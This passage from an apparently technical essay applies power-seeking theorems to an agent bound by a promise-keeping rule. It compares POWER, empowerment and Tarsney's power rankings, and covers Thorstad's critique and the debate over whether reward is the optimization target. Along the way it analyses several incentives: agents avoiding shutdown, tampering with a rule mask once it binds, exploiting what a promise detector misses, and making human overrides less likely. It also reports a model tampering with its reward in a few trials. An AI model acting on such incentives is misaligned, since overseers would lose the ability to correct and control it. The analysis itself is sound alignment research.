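Suppose that the rule permits n complete histories after action a and m after action b, and that these are the only two actions. Take a goal with a single best history among the n + m permitted ones. There are (n + m)! ways to rearrange the utilities, and each history receives the highest utility in (n + m − 1)! of them. The share of permutations that favour a is therefore

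n × (n + m − 1)!/(n + m)! = n/(n + m)

In the secret example, the agent has two permitted histories after declining and one after promising, so declining is better under 2/3 of permutations, as in the table for record goals. This fraction stays the same if the permutations also cover the forbidden history, provided all four utilities differ, because the three permitted histories still appear in every order equally often.

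The formula requires a unique best history. If two of the three permitted histories tie for best, declining is strictly better in one of the three permutations, and the agent is indifferent in the other two.

The imbalance grows quickly with time. In a variant of the 2 × 2 image example, flipping the first pixel no longer kills the agent but works like a promise, so an agent that flips it at the first step may never flip it again. There are then 3⁴⁹ permitted histories after this act, compared with 4⁴⁹ after flipping the second pixel. The odds against the binding act are (4/3)⁴⁹ to 1, or about 1.3 million to 1. A rule that removed only one action in a hundred for 1,000 steps would produce odds of about 23,000 to 1.

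If the agent had to leave the first pixel alone from the second step onwards, whatever it did at the first, the split would be even, with 3⁴⁹ histories on each side. A prohibition creates a tendency when the agent's own choice determines whether it applies, not merely because it removes options. Prohibitions that depend on promises, loans and consent are of this kind.

These odds also depend heavily on the type of goal. If the goal concerns only the final image, an agent that has made the binding flip can still reach 4 of the 8 possible images. Flipping the second pixel first leaves all 8 within reach, so it is optimal for every such goal, but the binding flip is also optimal for half of those with a single best image. The 1.3 million to 1 odds come mostly from goals that distinguish between sequences of flips that end in the same image.

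### Repairing the theorems

The secret example is small enough to work out by hand. For larger models, a modeller would want to use the general results from Turner and colleagues, who assume that every action is available in every state, but this is not true under a mask.

The repair is to keep each forbidden action in the model but make it do what a permitted action does. Choose one permitted action m(s, q) in each augmented state, and for every forbidden action a let

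T″(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = T′(s′, q′ | s, q, m(s, q))

At (talk, 1), for example, "disclose" now has the same effect as "withhold". Replacing every forbidden action in a redirected-model policy with m(s, q) gives a rule-abiding policy that visits the same states. Every rule-abiding policy is also a policy in the redirected model. The two models therefore have the same visit distributions and the same POWER. The duplicate actions don't change POWER, because F(s) is a set and contains each visit distribution only once.

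The modeller's choice of permitted action to replace a prohibited one matters for an agent that picks actions at random, but not for an optimal agent. If the colleague is present and "disclose" redirects to "stop", the random agent silences him two times out of three.

Sending forbidden actions to a new terminal state called "violation" would be a mistake. The agent would then have two possible endings after promising, and its POWER would be 2/3, as if there were no rule, because goals that reward being in "violation" would count as much as any others.

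World goals need a second repair because the theorems rearrange rewards among all states. For example, the goal that gives "public" a reward of 1 and everything else 0 puts a reward of 1 on two of the eight states in the augmented model. Two such rewards can be placed in 28 ways, and only 4 of them give the same reward to both versions of every world state. The other 24 are record goals. One of them rewards (public, 0) and (private, 1), so the agent earns the reward by disclosing without having made a promise or by keeping a promise.

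To stay within world goals, the modeller can project each visit distribution onto the world states by adding up the visits over all memory states:

g(s) = Σ f(s, q), summed over q

The value of a policy for a world goal is then g · R, and the permutations rearrange only the rewards of world states. Write G(s, q) for the set of projected visit distributions that the rule permits from (s, q). If φ is a swap of world states and φG(s′, q′) ⊆ G(s, q), then

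POWER((s, q), γ) ≥most POWER((s′, q′), γ)

The pairing argument behind Proposition 6.6 still applies, because relabelling the visits and the rewards together leaves every sum unchanged. The secret example needs no relabelling. The agent can do everything from (talk, 0) that it can do from (talk, 1), so an agent that declined has at least as much POWER for every distribution over world goals, not only for most.

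The result about optimal actions needs an extra condition. In the augmented model, the agent's memory may separate the states that follow different actions. Once we project, those states can overlap, since both promising and declining can lead to "private". If a third action also leads there, a swap meant to compare two actions may change the value of the third. It is enough that φ turns every visit distribution available after any other action into one available from the same starting state.

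To see why, suppose that φ also maps the options after a′ into the options after a, and that under some world goal a′ is optimal and a is not. After the swap, a is worth at least as much as a′ was before, and a′ is worth at most as much as a was. No other action is worth more than the old optimum. So a is now optimal and a′ is not. Every goal that favours a′ alone has a partner that favours a alone, which gives

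P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

Turner and Tadepalli offer another way to restrict the goals. They define an orbit inside a given set, which discards any permutation that takes a goal out of the set, and their theorem about n permutations requires every permuted goal to stay inside it. If the set contains all world goals and the four world states have different rewards, the eight augmented states give 24 permitted arrangements, the same as projection. But if the modeller deletes (start, 1), which the agent can never reach, "start" has one version and each of the other world states has two. The reward for "start" then can't move to any of the others, so only 6 arrangements remain. Projection gives 24 whether or not (start, 1) is deleted.

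For record goals, the original permutations are the right ones. Turner and colleagues point out that many environments contain similar parts, such as three identical rooms, and that swapping these parts gives the symmetry their theorems need. A promise bit divides the state space in a similar way. Without the rule, swapping (s, 0) with (s, 1) for every state except "start" maps the agent's options after promising onto all its options after declining. With the rule, and with "disclose" redirected, the same swap maps them onto only some of those options. Proposition 6.9 then applies at every discount rate, so declining is optimal at least as often as promising for most distributions over record goals. The share of record goals for which declining is optimal depends on γ. With uniform rewards, it is 1/2 when γ is close to 0, because only the rewards for the two versions of "talk" matter, and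 it approaches 2/3 as γ tends to 1.

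## Which goals and which actions the measure should count

POWER at "start" in the secret example is 2/3, 3/4 or 4/5, depending on whether goals may refer to the promise and whether the rule applies. Each figure is correct under its own assumptions, so choosing between them requires a view about what the agent might want and which of its abilities matter.

### World goals, record goals and whole histories

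A world goal is for the secret to be public or private, and it does not include the prohibition. The mask limits how the agent may reach that goal, much as Nozick's side constraints limit the pursuit of any goal. World goals suit an agent with an ordinary reward and a mask, but not one that complies because of a penalty. A reward machine that subtracts c for disclosing at (talk, 1) gives the agent a record goal, so an average over world goals would leave out the goal the designer chose.

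Record goals let the agent care about its own past acts, as consequentialised deontology does. One such goal gives a reward of 1 to every ending except (public, 1), the ending with a broken promise, which gets 0. An agent with this goal keeps its promises even without a mask. But the goal has four rearrangements, one for each ending that could get the 0. Only one of them penalises a broken promise, and another penalises a kept promise by the same amount. Someone might treat the rearrangements as equally likely if they knew nothing about the agent, but not if they had trained it to keep promises.

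With goals over whole histories, any behaviour is optimal for some goal. In a deterministic world, the modeller can assign a utility of 1 to the history the agent produced and 0 to every other history. In the secret example, the ending and the promise bit already identify the whole history, so any behaviour is also optimal for some record goal. The two classes differ once the agent has a choice that leaves no record. If it can greet the friend or stay silent before "start", there are eight histories but still four recorded endings, and only a history goal can favour the greeting. World goals are more restrictive, since none of them makes promising and then disclosing better than declining and then disclosing.

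### The dispute over the action log

Turner and his critics argued about this choice in a long online discussion. They considered an action logger, a device that writes every action into the state and affects nothing else, like the unread blog in Turner's *MDPs are not subjective*. A critic doubted that such a trivial addition could remove the tendency to favour survival.

Turner answered by using the old model's goals in the new model. If none of these goals depends on the log, each action is optimal exactly as often as in the old model, and agents still tend to avoid shutdown. This tendency disappears only when the average also includes goals that depend on the log.

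The critic replied that the average should weight each goal by the chance of meeting an AI system with that goal. This would probably require a simplicity prior, which gives more weight to goals with shorter descriptions. An arbitrary reward function of n yes-or-no actions needs a table with 2ⁿ entries, or more than a million for 20 actions, so most goals that depend on the log would get very little weight. Turner objected that many goals about the log have short descriptions. For example, a goal can give a reward of 1 if the log begins with five particular actions and 0 otherwise.

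How short a goal's description is also depends on the vocabulary. Another participant imagined a bot that wants only to be innocent. Its goal is very hard to specify by listing consequences, but easy if the language already has a term for the badness of the sins the bot has committed. Act labels and memory states provide terms of this kind. Once the modeller adds them, "never disclose while the bit is 1" is a short description, so a simplicity prior may give record goals more weight after the encoding than before it.

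The critic also imagined a sales chatbot whose reward is the money a customer pays. The best policy might include a message that lets the chatbot take control of the customer's computer, and then of many others. Turner pointed out that in the critic's model the agent can send any text at every step, whatever happens in the world, so it can't gain or lose options, and most goals favour no particular kind of message. Both could be right, because the critic was talking about a reward that a company might well choose, while Turner was talking about all the rewards that the model allows.

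They also disagreed about whether logs are unusual. The critic said that a security camera also records what a robot does. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can't affect the camera's recording, whereas the logger keeps writing. A promise resembles the camera's recording because the friend remembers it. An agent that wants to keep the friend's trust cares whether it broke its word, even though its goal is about the world. The four-state model turns this into a record goal only because it leaves out the friend's memory.

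Turner's argument shows that the class of goals matters, not the number of states. The critic's argument shows that someone has to restrict that class, and that the theorems don't provide the grounds for doing so. Neither worked out a simplicity prior in detail.

Turner later examined goals that depend only on certain features of a state. In a small grid with two terminal squares on the left and three on the right, his earlier results guaranteed that at least half of the rearranged goals favour going right. If goals depend only on the shape drawn on a square, the guaranteed share rises to 2/3. This kind of restriction can also weaken a tendency. Goals might favour survival by 1,000 to 1 when defined over states, but split evenly when defined over a cruder set of features.

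The secret example gives some idea of how much the weighting matters. Let λ be the weight on world goals, with the rest spread evenly over record goals. Under the rule, as γ tends to 1, the shares of goals that strictly favour each choice are

declining: λ/2 + 2(1 − λ)/3

promising: (1 − λ)/3

The odds in favour of declining are 2 to 1 at λ = 0, 3.5 to 1 at λ = 0.5 and 15.5 to 1 at λ = 0.9. They favour declining at every λ because promising is never better under a world goal here. A prior that gives some record goals more weight than others can reverse this. If the modeller puts an extra weight w on goals that rank a kept promise first and spreads the remaining weight evenly over record goals, promising is better for a majority whenever w is above 1/4.

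### What the agent could do and what it may do

A mask removes actions from the model, but the agent can still physically take them. An agent that has promised not to disclose the secret can still disclose it, so its physical POWER is 2/3, although its permitted POWER is only 1/2.

Permitted POWER helps predict how a reliably compliant agent will behave, for example that it will avoid making promises. Physical POWER is the relevant measure for the damage that could follow if the prohibition later fails. A detector may miss a promise, a shield's model of the world may be wrong, or somebody may switch the mask off. If a rule forbids a system that controls a city's electricity from cutting the supply, permitted POWER leaves out the system's ability to cut it, even though a single software fault could let it do so.

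Masks used during training make this more pressing because, as with shields, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden act itself.

The gap between the two figures is the agent's average gain if the rule disappeared. After promising, the gap is 1/6 for world goals. With half of these goals, the agent prefers "private" and gains nothing, and with the other half it prefers "public" and gains 1/3 on average. At "start" the gap is zero, so an agent with a world goal has no reason to tamper with the mask until it has promised. If promising brought some benefit, the agent could have a reason to tamper earlier, since without the mask it could take the benefit and still disclose.

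For any goal that the model can express, removing a rule never lowers the best value the agent can reach, so the sign of the gap doesn't depend on the goal class. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a similar argument about human oversight. If humans may override an agent's goal, the agent can expect to achieve less of it, whatever the goal is, provided that the agent regards the goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overridden. The argument requires no distribution over goals. It covers only goals that don't depend on the overseers' welfare, though Clark argues that even an agent that values human welfare could have reason to make an override less likely. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive but not a prediction, because it gives the direction of the effect without its size.

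Both arguments apply only when all else is equal. If tampering with the mask is wrong in itself under the agent's goal, the agent has a reason not to tamper that a comparison of POWER with and without the rule leaves out.

### Empowerment

Since much of the trouble comes from averaging over goals, a measure without goals might seem better. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state they lead to. For n steps from state s,

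E(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

where I is mutual information, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to sequences of actions. If every action has a certain result and the agent can reach k different states in n steps, empowerment is log₂ k.

In the original secret example, the agent can reach two world states, or four augmented states, in two steps from "start". The rule removes one of the four augmented states. With ten secrets and twenty steps, each of these counts, measured in bits, is ten times as large.

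| What counts as the resulting state | One secret, no rule | One secret, rule | Ten secrets, no rule | Ten secrets, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Augmented state | 2 bits | 1.58 bits | 20 bits | 15.85 bits |

The modeller still has to choose which states count as different results, rather than which states a goal may distinguish. Turner's image example, with four pixels and 50 flips, shows how much this choice matters. After the first flip, an agent that has "died" has no empowerment over the final image, while a surviving agent has 3 bits. If the result includes a log of all the actions, both have 98 bits, because each can still choose among 4⁴⁹ sequences.

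Empowerment has some advantages over POWER. With ten secrets, the rule reduces empowerment from 20 bits to 15.85 but hardly changes POWER. Empowerment is also unaffected by a memory state that the agent can't influence. The bit that alternates between odd and even steps lowered POWER at "talk" but leaves empowerment at 1 bit, because after any fixed number of steps the bit has the same value whatever the agent did.

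Chance affects the two measures differently. Bring back the colleague, who leaks a withheld secret with probability 0.9 unless the agent stops him. After promising, the agent may withhold or stop him, and its one-step empowerment over world states is

log₂(1 + 0.9 × 0.1^(1/9)) ≈ 0.76 bits

compared with 1 bit if it may also disclose. POWER falls only from about 0.67 to 0.65. But empowerment treats all results alike. Control over whether a light is on counts for as much as control over whether the secret gets out. It also doesn't indicate which action an agent will choose, unless the agent is trying to maximise empowerment.

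### When power is a default goal

Tarsney compares positions by what they make possible, without insisting on a single number for power. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the other does and at least one more. An agent with a randomly drawn utility function is strictly more likely to choose the position with more power, provided the distribution of utility functions treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

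When the rule is in force and outcomes are world states, declining gives more power than promising on this definition. If outcomes are augmented states instead, the definition doesn't rank the two, because declining offers (public, 0) and (private, 0), promising offers only (private, 1), and neither set contains the other. Declining ranks higher on Tarsney's broader definition, which lets the modeller relabel outcomes before comparing the sets. In general, though, a higher rank on that definition guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other.

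One of Tarsney's proofs shows why no complete ranking can always predict a random agent's choice. Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent's utilities | Best value under A | Best value under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 ("easy to please") | 1 | 5/6 |
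| 1, 0, 0, 0 ("hard to please") | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that likes almost everything wants to avoid the worst outcome, while an agent that likes almost nothing wants a better chance of the best one. POWER doesn't capture this difference, since the average best value is 0.6 for both options when rewards are independent and uniform.

Tarsney expects power to predict more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the ability to bring about any outcome with near certainty. Whether it does also depends on what counts as an outcome. Under the rule, an agent at "start" has absolute power over the two world endings but not over the four recorded ones. Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. His prediction about very powerful agents is therefore most useful for goals that ignore most of the record.

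He also considers agents with preferences about their own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, aversion is as likely as attraction, so a tendency towards power might remain. But a designer who penalises promise-breaking throughout training does know something about the agent.

### From keeping options to taking control

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks how far such theorems support the fear that AI systems will disempower humanity. That fear depends on the claim that many agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open, but only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

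The secret example illustrates the gap, because an agent that declines to promise keeps more options open without taking control away from anybody. Tarsney gives another example, in which a group is ordering a pizza and everyone would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested. Each person then has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Gaining power tends to disempower others when people want different things and won't defer to each other.

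Thorstad also questions whether a claim about "most" arrangements of rewards supports any conclusion about a particular agent. The agent acts on its own goals, and it has no extra reason to keep its options open just because other arrangements of its rewards would favour doing so. The count matters only if designers could easily have produced one of those other arrangements, which needs a separate argument. He imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent person to mug her.

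This objection is especially strong when the agent has a prohibition, because someone has deliberately chosen the labels, the mask or the penalty. Counting goals that favor breaking promises as often as goals that favor keeping them ignores that choice. But we also can't assume that the choice had the intended effect. In reply to the demand for precise probabilities, Tarsney writes that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent "would be more than enough to worry about". He adds that he hasn't argued that real systems will have anything like random goals.

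The counts remain useful for comparing models. If the distribution over goals stays the same and only the mask changes, any change in how often declining is optimal comes from the rule. The goals need to be realistic only if the result is applied to a particular system.

### What training makes an agent want

Turner later came to doubt that the reward function used in training describes a trained agent's goals. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argued that common training methods will not produce agents that primarily value reward. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the agent may end up pursuing something other than reward. He has since added a warning to some of his posts on power-seeking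 that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. He now thinks we can learn something from the theorems about the goals an agent represents internally, but not about optimal policies for a training reward.

*when is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's essay covers only certain methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. To defend the essay, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude in steps that might have led it to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Even so, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

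The penalty used to train an agent with a prohibition can therefore differ from the goal the agent ends up with. Training with a penalty for broken promises might produce an agent that cares about keeping its word, one that avoids making promises, or one that has learned what the promise detector misses. One of Turner's critics raised the possibility that neural networks readily become deontological agents and rarely become planners that pursue consequences. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward function might do well without seeking power.

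Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem doesn't require the agent to want reward, as long as changing the reward function changes which ending the trained agent brings about. A mask in training limits the effect of changing the reward function, because no choice of rewards can train an agent to disclose after promising if that action is never available. If the mask later failed, the agent's behaviour would depend on how its training generalises, which neither physical nor permitted POWER measures.
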